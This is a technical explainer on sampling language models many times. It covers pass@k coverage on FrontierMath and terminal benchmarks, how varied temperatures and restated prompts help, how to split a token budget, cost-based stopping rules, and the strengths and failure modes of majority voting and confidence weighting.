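For several of Brown and colleagues' models, coverage grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. If this continued indefinitely, each doubling would add the same amount and any test would eventually reach 100%. Epoch AI tested the idea by running GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, 32 times on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the results:

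| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gains shrank by about one point with each doubling, so Epoch expected GPT-5 to level off below 50%. It then picked ten problems that no model had solved and had GPT-5 attempt each of them 100 more times. GPT-5 failed every time. This doesn't prove that p was zero, since a problem with a p of 1% would still go unsolved after 132 attempts about a quarter of the time. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where GPT-5 gets each step right half the time. GPT-5 would solve the whole problem in about one in a thousand attempts, and would need 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving it.

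Adding all the other runs Epoch had collected, from several companies' models, raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. Epoch extrapolated the remaining gains and estimated that the share would stay below 70% even if all these models were run endlessly.

That ceiling was partly due to errors in the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In 2025, it had allowed for errors in only 10%. If no attempt could score on the flagged problems, the highest possible result was about 67%, close to the estimated ceiling. The version released in June corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1-3 and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

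Better models also raised the ceiling, so a ceiling measured by repeating one generation of models is a poor forecast of what the next can do. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, before the corrections, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the three easier tiers in one run, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 runs. On the hardest tier, all models together had solved 13 of the 48 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. One run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no model had solved before. Ten additional runs of GPT-5.4 added one more, and by then models had solved 20 of the 48 at least once. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of this tier, which left almost nothing for repeated runs to add.

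Success rates are near zero again on harder problems, even for current models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so the checker is almost perfect, and it gets one attempt per problem with up to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other AI systems solved none. One failed attempt doesn't show that a problem is out of reach. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem would fail all 68 about half the time. But it would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of solving a particular problem, which could cost about $90,000 at up to $300 an attempt. Epoch AI lists 17 of the problems as solved since then, by people or AI systems, so at least those were possible.

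### Small models with 32 attempts

Repeated attempts can partly make up for using a weaker model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two 9-billion-parameter models, small enough to run on a personal device, with the much larger open model GLM-5.2. Each model attempted 189 command-line tasks 32 times each, 100 from TBLite and 89 from the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every attempt started in a fresh environment, and the benchmark's own test programs checked the result.

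| Model | TBLite, 1 attempt | TBLite, 32 attempts | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 1 attempt | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 21.6% | 56.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 62.3% | |

With 32 attempts, Tmax-9B solved more TBLite tasks than GLM-5.2 did with one, and about as many on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GLM-5.2's lead on TBLite shrank from 17.7 points when both models had one attempt to 8 points when both had 32, and its lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 shrank by less. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best systems on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, where the top score was 87.4%.

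The tasks differ greatly in ways the averages don't show. On a task that involved registering a machine-learning model, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times. On another, about authentication over a network connection, Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded, while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. Someone using Qwen3.5-9B could solve the first task by retrying, but after 32 failures at the second, switching models would make more sense.

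### Making the attempts differ

Repeated attempts help only if they differ in ways that affect whether they succeed. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate on half the possible wordings of a problem and no chance on the other half. Picking one wording at random and making 20 attempts with it gives a 44% chance of at least one correct answer, because half the time the chosen wording can't succeed. Picking a new wording at random for each attempt gives a 5% chance every time, and a 64% chance over 20 attempts. The same reasoning applies to other things a user can vary, such as the temperature or the choice of model.

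Brown and colleagues relied on temperature alone to make attempts differ. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, suggested that a single temperature misses some solutions. They ran four small Qwen3 models on five tests, with 1,024 attempts per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. The share of problems solved was, on average, 7.3 percentage points higher with the attempts from all temperatures combined than with the 1,024 attempts at 0.6 alone.

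This comparison gives the combination of temperatures about twelve times as many attempts. To test whether the extra attempts explained the gain, the researchers had Qwen3-4B make 13,312 attempts at one temperature on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The model solved no more problems than it had with 1,024 attempts, while combining temperatures solved two more. Some of the extra attempts did give the right answer to new problems, but GPT-5, acting as a judge, found that the model had only guessed it. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and a checker that looks only at the final answer would accept it.

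Some of the difference between temperatures may also be luck. On one problem, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate had been 0.2% at both, it would still have had about a 13% chance of failing every attempt at 0.9.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied the question in more detail, typically making 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For most problems, the success rate has a single peak. It is either 100% at temperature 0 and falls as the temperature rises, or zero at temperature 0 and rises to a peak before falling. They calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures and found that it beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of this advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit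 the number of attempts. The best temperature differs between problems, but the ranges that work reasonably well overlap so much that one setting suits most problems. Spreading attempts evenly over a range was only slightly worse than using a well-chosen single temperature, so it is a sensible choice for someone who can't tune the setting.

**Restated problems.** Many current models ignore the temperature setting, but users can still change the prompt. *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance* (Dalal, Segal and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called Variator, which has a model rewrite a programming problem k times with a new background story, wording and variable names, then attempts each version once. A problem about tiling a royal road might become one about painting a spaceship that requires the same calculation.

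The researchers give a theoretical argument for why restating a problem should help. They assume that each restatement shifts the success rate by a random amount of up to w in either direction, but never below 0 or above 1. If the original has a success rate of zero and w is 20 percentage points, half the restatements stay at zero and the other half average 10%. Each attempt with a new restatement then has a 5% chance of success, and ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success, while repeating the original would never work. On easy problems, restatements do slightly worse on average, but this hardly matters when several attempts are allowed. The argument is weakest in assuming that a model can solve some restatements of a problem it otherwise never solves, which is plausible when the original wording causes the failure, but not when the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

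They tested Variator on 60 difficult programming problems with two reasoning models from early 2025. They also repeated the comparison with a restated version of each problem, because the problems were public and the models might have seen them in training.

| Model and problems | 1 attempt, same wording | 1 attempt, restated | 20 attempts, same wording | 20 attempts, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
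| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public | 29.8% | 26.5% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| o3-mini, public | 57.1% | 55.3% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new | 26.2% | 26.5% | 42.7% | 48.2% |
| o3-mini, new | 56.4% | 55.3% | 74.6% | 76.6% |

The larger gains on the new problems are probably exaggerated. Dalal and colleagues put estimated success rates directly into the coverage formula, the shortcut that underestimates coverage on average. The error is larger with fewer attempts, and on the new problems they had only 20 attempts at the fixed wording, compared with 480 at its restatements. For a problem with a true success rate of 2%, estimates from 20 attempts would give an average coverage of 23%, when the true coverage is 33%. On the public problems, where both estimates came from 150 attempts, restating added less than one point. Writing the restatements also takes extra work, and human experts judged about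 6% of them to be harder or easier than the original.

Mixing models added little in Epoch AI's experiment. Epoch sorted its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems solved were solved in at least two groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, with 14 problems that no other model solved. It was the only one that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure published results. Giving a model a new tool may therefore help more than adding another model with the same abilities.

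### One long attempt or several short ones

A fixed budget allows one long attempt or several shorter ones. If the long attempt has a 60% chance of solving a problem, ten short ones do at least as well when each has at least an 8.8% chance. But a short attempt may have too few tokens to solve the problem, in which case repeating it won't help.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured this trade-off with six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten attempts that each had a tenth of it. An attempt could submit several answers and counted as a success if any of them was correct, so both cases had a perfect checker.

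| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten short attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

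The percentages are for the largest budgets tested, from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting the budget helped most on the two tests where models answer from knowledge and reasoning, without tools. HealthBench has no clear correct answers, so the researchers counted a response as correct if it scored above the median. On tasks with tools, an attempt needs enough tokens to explore, run programs and fix mistakes. Ten attempts at a SWE-Bench Pro task became the better choice only when each had more than 2 million tokens.

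On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short attempts on FrontierMath, although 12 problems are too few to give this result much weight. Newer models probably gain less because they make better use of a long attempt and solve more problems on the first try. For a recent model working on a long task with tools, it makes sense to allow a generous token limit first and use the remaining budget for further attempts.

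### Cost per solved problem and when to stop

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, repeating until one succeeds costs c/p on average. A model with half the success rate is therefore cheaper per solution if its attempts cost less than half as much. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite at 2024 prices. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the 300 faults, or about 12 cents per solved fault. One attempt per fault with GPT-4o cost $39 in total and solved 24.0% (about 54 cents each), and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7% (about 64 cents each).

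The cheapest model overall may be a poor choice for the hardest problems. On the model-registration task, Qwen3.5-9B would be worth using only if it cost less than 1/29 as much per attempt as GLM-5.2. Brown and colleagues likewise found that, with the same amount of computation, the smaller of two Llama 3 models solved more mathematics problems, but the larger one almost always did better on competitive programming.

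The number of attempts needed for each additional solution also rises steeply. In Epoch AI's GPT-5 experiment, one attempt at each problem left 205 unsolved. A second attempt at those would have solved 16 more, or about one for every 13 attempts. After 16 attempts, 160 problems remained unsolved, and another 16 attempts at each solved only four more, or one for every 640 attempts.

A simple rule is to stop when the chance that the next attempt succeeds, multiplied by the value of a solution, is less than the cost of the attempt. Each failure lowers that chance because it is evidence that the problem is hard. In the earlier example with success rates of 50% and 1%, the first attempt at a randomly chosen problem has a 25.5% chance of succeeding. After five failures the next attempt has a 2.6% chance, and after six it has a 1.8% chance. If an attempt costs $1 and a solution is worth $50, the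 sixth attempt is worth making and the seventh isn't. If a solution is worth more than $100, even a 1% chance justifies another attempt, so the user should never stop before finding one. This assumes the user knows that no problem has a success rate of zero, which is rarely the case in practice.

Repeated answers can also indicate when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt once a model had submitted three equivalent answers in a row. On FrontierMath, 90% of the gain from allowing more than one submission came within three submissions, and most unsuccessful attempts ended because the model repeated its answer, well before it ran out of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, reaching 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions, and telling the model whether each answer was correct raised the total gain from 9 to 25 points. On Terminal-Bench, reaching 90% took 14 submissions without that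 feedback and five with it.

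## Taking a majority vote when answers cannot be checked

Someone who asks a model the same physics question twenty times may get several different answers and have no test program or proof assistant to check them. They can still use *majority voting*, which means returning the most frequent final answer across the attempts, even if it has under half the votes. Research papers usually call this *self-consistency*.

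### The procedure and its first results

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method in three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its working before it answers. They did this by placing a few worked examples before the question, whereas a reasoning model needs no examples.
2. Make several independent attempts at a temperature above 0, so that the workings differ.
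3. Take the final answer from each attempt, ignore the working, and return the answer that occurs most often.

One of the questions describes a 60-mile bicycle trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two sampled attempts reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations. A vote counts together all attempts that reach the same answer, so it can find an answer that greedy decoding misses.

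On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 attempts. A version of GPT-3 improved from 60.1% to 78.0%. Gains were much smaller on some other tests. On common-sense questions, for example, PaLM improved from 79.0% to 80.7%. These models are now several generations old, and they had far more room to improve on school mathematics than current models do.

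### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each juror independently picks the right one with probability p. The majority of an odd number of jurors, N, is right with probability

Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(N − i), summed over every i greater than N/2

If p is above 50%, this probability rises towards 100% as the jury grows. If p is below 50%, it falls towards zero.

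| Votes | Majority correct if p = 60% | Majority correct if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A vote therefore amplifies whichever way the jurors already lean. Improving on a single answer takes at least three votes. With two, the user has to pick one at random when they disagree, so the result is still correct with probability p overall.

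Most questions have more than two possible answers, so a correct answer can win with much less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time. In 100 attempts, the correct answer will get about 30 votes and each wrong one about 7, so the correct answer will almost certainly win even though about 70 of the attempts are wrong.

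Now suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the correct one still has 30%, and the rest is scattered among other answers. The correct answer then wins only about 10% of the time with 100 votes, and less than 0.01% of the time with 1,000. The success rate p is the same in both cases, so p alone doesn't determine whether a vote will help.

### The limit of more votes

A model's *modal answer* to a problem is the one it gives most often. As the number of attempts N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, because the standard error of that share shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If one answer is more probable than every other, it will almost always win the vote once N is large enough. The accuracy of voting on a single problem therefore approaches 100% if the modal answer is correct and 0% if it is wrong. Averaged over a test, accuracy approaches the share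 of problems whose modal answer is correct, as Bay and Yearick prove.

In the coat example from the first section, the model's most common answer is $50, so a majority vote returns the right price. If the model had been more likely to write "plus" than "divided", about two thirds of the votes would have gone to $48, and adding more votes would have made that wrong answer more likely to win.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists steadily rising accuracy among the properties of majority voting. That is true for a problem with a correct modal answer, under the assumptions above, but it need not be true for a whole test. Consider a test of questions with two possible answers, where the model has a success rate of 85% on half the questions and 40% on the other half:

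| Votes | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 64.6% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 25% | 62.2% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 51% |

Three votes are slightly better than one, but a hundred are much worse. As votes are added, accuracy on the easy questions soon has almost no room to improve, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this rise and fall with GPT-3.5. One of their tests asked it to judge 500 factual claims, choosing from four verdicts, and its accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model chose the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so more votes made the error more likely. Chen and colleagues also derived the best number of votes for a test like the one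 in the table. If a share α of the questions have a success rate of p₁, above 50%, and the rest have a success rate of p₂, below 50%, then in cases where accuracy rises and then falls, the peak is near

N = 2 × ln[(α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the test in the table, this gives about 4, and the best odd number of votes is three. In practice, someone would have to estimate these success rates from questions with known answers.

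### How often voting hurts

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without special training in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A majority vote over 64 attempts had lower expected accuracy than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

Voting lowered the success rate on most questions but raised the overall score, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A question with a success rate of 15% can lose at most 15 points, while one where the correct answer narrowly leads with 35% can gain up to 65, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. The losses matter less to someone who cares about the average score than to someone with one hard question, who can't tell whether it is among those that gain.

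### The gap between coverage and voting

Bay and Yearick compared voting with coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, using existing records of repeated attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Majority vote | Coverage | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 256 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% | 10,000 |

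For the smallest model, the vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 attempts and changed little after that, although the model produced a correct answer at least once for almost 90% of the problems. Its single-attempt success rate was above one half on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems the model usually got wrong. The wrong answers to those problems varied enough for the correct answer to be the most frequent.

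All three models are from 2024, and the first has only about a billion parameters. Coverage also includes lucky guesses, so the gap somewhat overstates how many more problems the models could really solve.

The best current models have much less to gain from a vote on short questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared a single attempt with a vote over five on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they were typically wrong all five times. For GPT-5, the vote corrected 18 answers and spoiled none, a gain of 1.7 points. Small models were this consistent on only 35% to 45% of the questions. They gained 3.9 to 4.9 points, but the vote spoiled many answers as well as correcting many. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it corrected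 98 answers and spoiled 58.

The results from Humanity's First Exam, described earlier, limit how much voting could help newer models. A vote can't return an answer that no attempt produced, so a vote over four attempts can't score higher than pass@4. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pass@4 is only 0.1 points above the single-attempt score. The gap is 3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 points for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

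### Whether reasoning makes wrong answers agree

Voting works best when wrong answers are scattered, so it matters whether reasoning training changes how they are distributed. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Both modes use the same trained model, so differences in training can't explain differences between their results. The study also included four other open models, making eight when each Qwen3 mode is counted separately. Each attempted 1,171 questions eight times, for 74,944 attempts.

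For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, would be the same. If a question has n wrong attempts, and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, this chance is

Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers

Among six wrong attempts, the share of pairs that give the same answer is 0 if all six differ, 1 if all six agree, and 0.4 if they split into two groups of three, each with its own answer.

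| Test | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |

Reasoning made wrong answers match each other more often in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and both model sizes. This could happen because a reasoning model makes errors only on harder questions, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such questions, and all nine showed the same effect. The evidence still comes mainly from one family of models.

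More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduces the number of questions on which voting gives the wrong answer. With reasoning, the share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts were correct fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts removed about a quarter of single-attempt errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

When most attempts at a question were wrong, a vote still found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is consistent with concentrated errors making a vote less effective, but it could be due to chance. Turning off reasoning to get more varied answers would therefore be a mistake, because it greatly increases the number of errors.

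### Correlated errors or one popular wrong answer

Researchers disagree about why voting stops helping. One explanation is that the attempts' errors are correlated, so many votes carry the information of only a few. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, starts from this idea and uses the earlier formula for the effective number of samples, by which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. Bay and Yearick argue that a single model is limited by its errors concentrating on one wrong answer.

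For repeated attempts by one model at one problem, Bay and Yearick have the stronger argument. Once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, like rolls of a loaded die. In records from five sessions with the same model, a problem's success rate varied between sessions little more than chance would produce. The correlation they found across whole tests, described earlier, comes from differences in difficulty between problems and doesn't show which answer will win a vote. In the earlier example, the correct answer's share was 30% in both cases and the correlation between *correct* and *incorrect* results was the same, but the vote succeeded when the errors were scattered and failed when they were concentrated.

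Nitarach found negative correlations in all 19 cases where a correlation could be calculated, and concluded that random sampling had already made the errors independent. But the formula used gives −1/(N − 1) for any N attempts that include both correct and incorrect answers, regardless of how many are correct. For eight such attempts, the result is always −0.14, so these figures don't measure how the errors were related.

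The contest scores in the same paper are more informative. In AIMO 3, a 2026 competition in which AI systems solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, Nitarach ran the open model gpt-oss-120b with eight votes per problem. With the same prompt for every vote, it averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then tested three mixtures of prompts, in which some of the eight attempts followed other strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. The mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38, in one run each. All three scores are within one standard deviation of the average, so they show no benefit from varied prompts, but three runs are too few to support Nitarach's claim that more variety makes performance worse. Changing the model had a much larger effect, as the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with the same number of votes.

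In principle, varying the prompt could help if each version had a different most common wrong answer. Suppose two prompts each give the correct answer 30% of the time, but the first gives the wrong answer X 40% of the time and the second gives a different wrong answer, Y, 40% of the time. Voting with either prompt alone selects a wrong answer. If half the votes come from each, X and Y get 20% each and the correct answer wins with 30%. Mixing the prompts won't help if both have the same most common wrong answer, or if the second prompt makes correct answers rarer.

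The same reasoning applies to mixing models. Correlated errors are a problem because different models often make the same mistake. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges, whose errors were so similar that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

A vote also shows how many attempts agree, which might indicate whether to trust the winner. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, answers with more agreement were much more likely to be correct. Althoubi compared random pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer from the Qwen3 models. Counting ties as half, the correct answer had more agreement in about 92% to 96% of pairs on MATH-500, and in 81% to 89% on the four other tests combined. Agreement is therefore useful for ranking answers, at least in mathematics.

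A majority vote is much less reliable on hard multiple-choice questions, where there are few possible wrong answers and guesses often coincide. In Bahuguna's experiment, even on the questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Althoubi cites an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where over 80% of its answers agreed, although that audit didn't record the exact versions of the models. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options, the vote's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Users can reduce this false agreement by shuffling the options for each attempt and counting votes by each option's text instead of its letter.

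A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. If it has learned the wrong date for a historical event, for example, all twenty attempts may give that date. Unanimous agreement therefore shows only that the model is consistent, though disagreement is still a good reason to doubt an answer.

Repeated answers within a single attempt are even weaker evidence, because they all depend on the same unfinished working and so aren't separate votes. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, interrupted a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model every 64 tokens on MATH-500 and asked for its current answer. When three answers in a row first agreed, with no sign of hesitation, the answer was right 50.5% of the time. When the same attempts ran to the end, 90.7% were right. In one case the model gave 37 as its answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

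### Weighting votes by confidence

Plain voting counts a confident attempt the same as a hesitant one. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tried to use the difference. At each step, they took the k most probable tokens and calculated

confidence = −(1/k) × Σ ln P(j), summed over those k tokens

When a model puts most of the probability on one next token, the other k − 1 candidates have tiny probabilities, so the confidence is high. Each attempt's weight is its average confidence across tokens, and the answer with the largest total weight wins.

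With 512 attempts per problem, this weighting alone changed the score by at most 0.4 points in all 14 combinations of model and test. The gains came from discarding most of the attempts. In one version, Fu and colleagues measured confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of each attempt and counted only the votes from the most confident 10%, about 51 attempts.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Only the most confident 10% vote |
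|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Discarding attempts raised the score in 11 of the 14 combinations and lowered it in three, for an average gain of 2.3 points. AIME and HMMT have only 30 problems each, so the largest gain, 14 points, is about four problems. The method can help when the correct answer wins the vote among the most confident attempts but not among all of them, and it lowers the score when a model is most confident about its errors, as GPT-OSS-120B seems to have been on HMMT. A user can't know whether discarding attempts will help without testing it on similar problems with known answers.

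Weighting also added little in later results. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Few answers changed because, to overturn a vote of five to three, the three attempts must have on average more than 1.67 times the weight of the five, and confidence scores rarely differ that much.

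The meaning of a confidence score can even reverse. Althoubi fitted a formula that estimates correctness from several signals. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer raised the estimate when reasoning was off and lowered it when reasoning was on.

Althoubi's experiment doesn't contradict the gains that Fu and colleagues report, because it used only eight attempts per question and didn't discard any. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 attempts, more than Althoubi but fewer than Fu and colleagues. Methods like those of Fu and colleagues again hardly changed the result of the vote unless they discarded all but 10% of the attempts.

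Confidence may be more useful for reducing the number of attempts. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the squared error of a vote's estimate into two parts. If the correct answer has probability p and there are n attempts, the error in using its share of the votes as a measure of its correctness is

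p(1 − p)/n + (1 − p)²

More attempts shrink the first part, while the second depends only on the model. Zhou and colleagues scored each answer by adding up the probabilities of the different workings that led to it, instead of counting them, and removed answers with very low totals. On four mathematics tests, their method matched the accuracy of a plain vote while using at most half as many attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it improved accuracy by only 1.3% on average over existing methods. All these methods need the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial services may not be able to see.

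Average accuracy can hide the harm a new selection method does. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting *rescues*, where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one, separately from *regressions*, where it replaces a correct majority answer with a wrong one. A method with 20 rescues and 15 regressions has the same net gain as one with 5 rescues and no regressions, but it is riskier for someone who depends on a particular answer.

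### How many votes are worth buying

The number of votes needed depends on how far the modal answer is ahead of its nearest rival. If their probabilities are a and b, the difference between their votes after N attempts averages N(a − b), with a variance of N × (a + b − (a − b)²). For the modal answer to be ahead with 95% probability, N must be about

2.7 × (a + b − (a − b)²) / (a − b)²

| Modal answer | Nearest rival | Votes needed |
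|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | about a dozen |
| 40% | 30% | about 200 |
| 35% | 30% | about 700 |

Close votes take the most attempts to settle, and the result is often the least useful. Several hundred attempts would show that one answer has 35% of the vote and another 30%, but such a small difference is weak evidence of which is correct.

Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 attempts, which gave most of the gain in their tests. Bay and Yearick conclude that a few dozen are enough. More attempts can still help on hard competition problems. Fu and colleagues report that voting over 512 attempts per problem raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82%, but this took about 100 million extra tokens for roughly four more correct answers.

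A user can stop early without changing the result once the leading answer is ahead by more than the number of attempts left. Bahuguna tried a looser rule of stopping after eight attempts if at least six agreed, and otherwise continuing to 64. This kept accuracy within 0.2 points of the level reached by always making 64 attempts, while the average number of attempts fell to 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

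When the total budget is fixed, extra votes can also take resources away from each attempt. Nitarach's system had five hours for the whole contest, so raising the number of votes for gpt-oss-20b from 8 to 32 left less time for each attempt. The success rate of a single attempt fell from 61% to 52%. The score fell from an average of 31 with 8 votes to 26 in the only run with 32. It makes sense to give each attempt enough time first, then make about five attempts and add more only if their answers disagree. If the answers are still divided after a few dozen attempts, a stronger model or a way to check the answers will probably help more than further votes.

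### Which answers count as the same

The software has to count different ways of writing the same answer as one answer. Suppose the correct answer has 30% of the votes, half written as "1/2" and half as "0.5", and a wrong answer has 20%. If the software only matches identical text, the wrong answer wins by 20% to 15%.

For numbers, the software can remove units and formatting, convert fractions and percentages to one form, and compare values. Algebraic expressions need a program that can check whether two formulas are equal. Bay and Yearick left out voting results for one mathematics test because their program could read only plain numbers. For multiple-choice questions, only the listed options should count. One model in Althoubi's study appeared to give 20 different answers to questions with four options, until Althoubi removed the responses that matched no option. Asking the model to put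 its final answer on a separate line in a fixed format avoids much of this work.

Short answers in words are harder to group. "The French Revolution" and "the revolution of 1789" mean the same thing, but no simple rule will match them. Another model can compare answers by meaning, but it may make mistakes. For example, it could treat "before 1789" and "by 1789" as equivalent and combine the votes for a right answer and a wrong one.

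Longer outputs rarely match. Twenty correct programs for the same task may all be written differently, so each would get one vote. One can run them on the same inputs and group those that produce the same outputs, but programs that share a bug will also form a group, and the chosen inputs may not reveal the bug.

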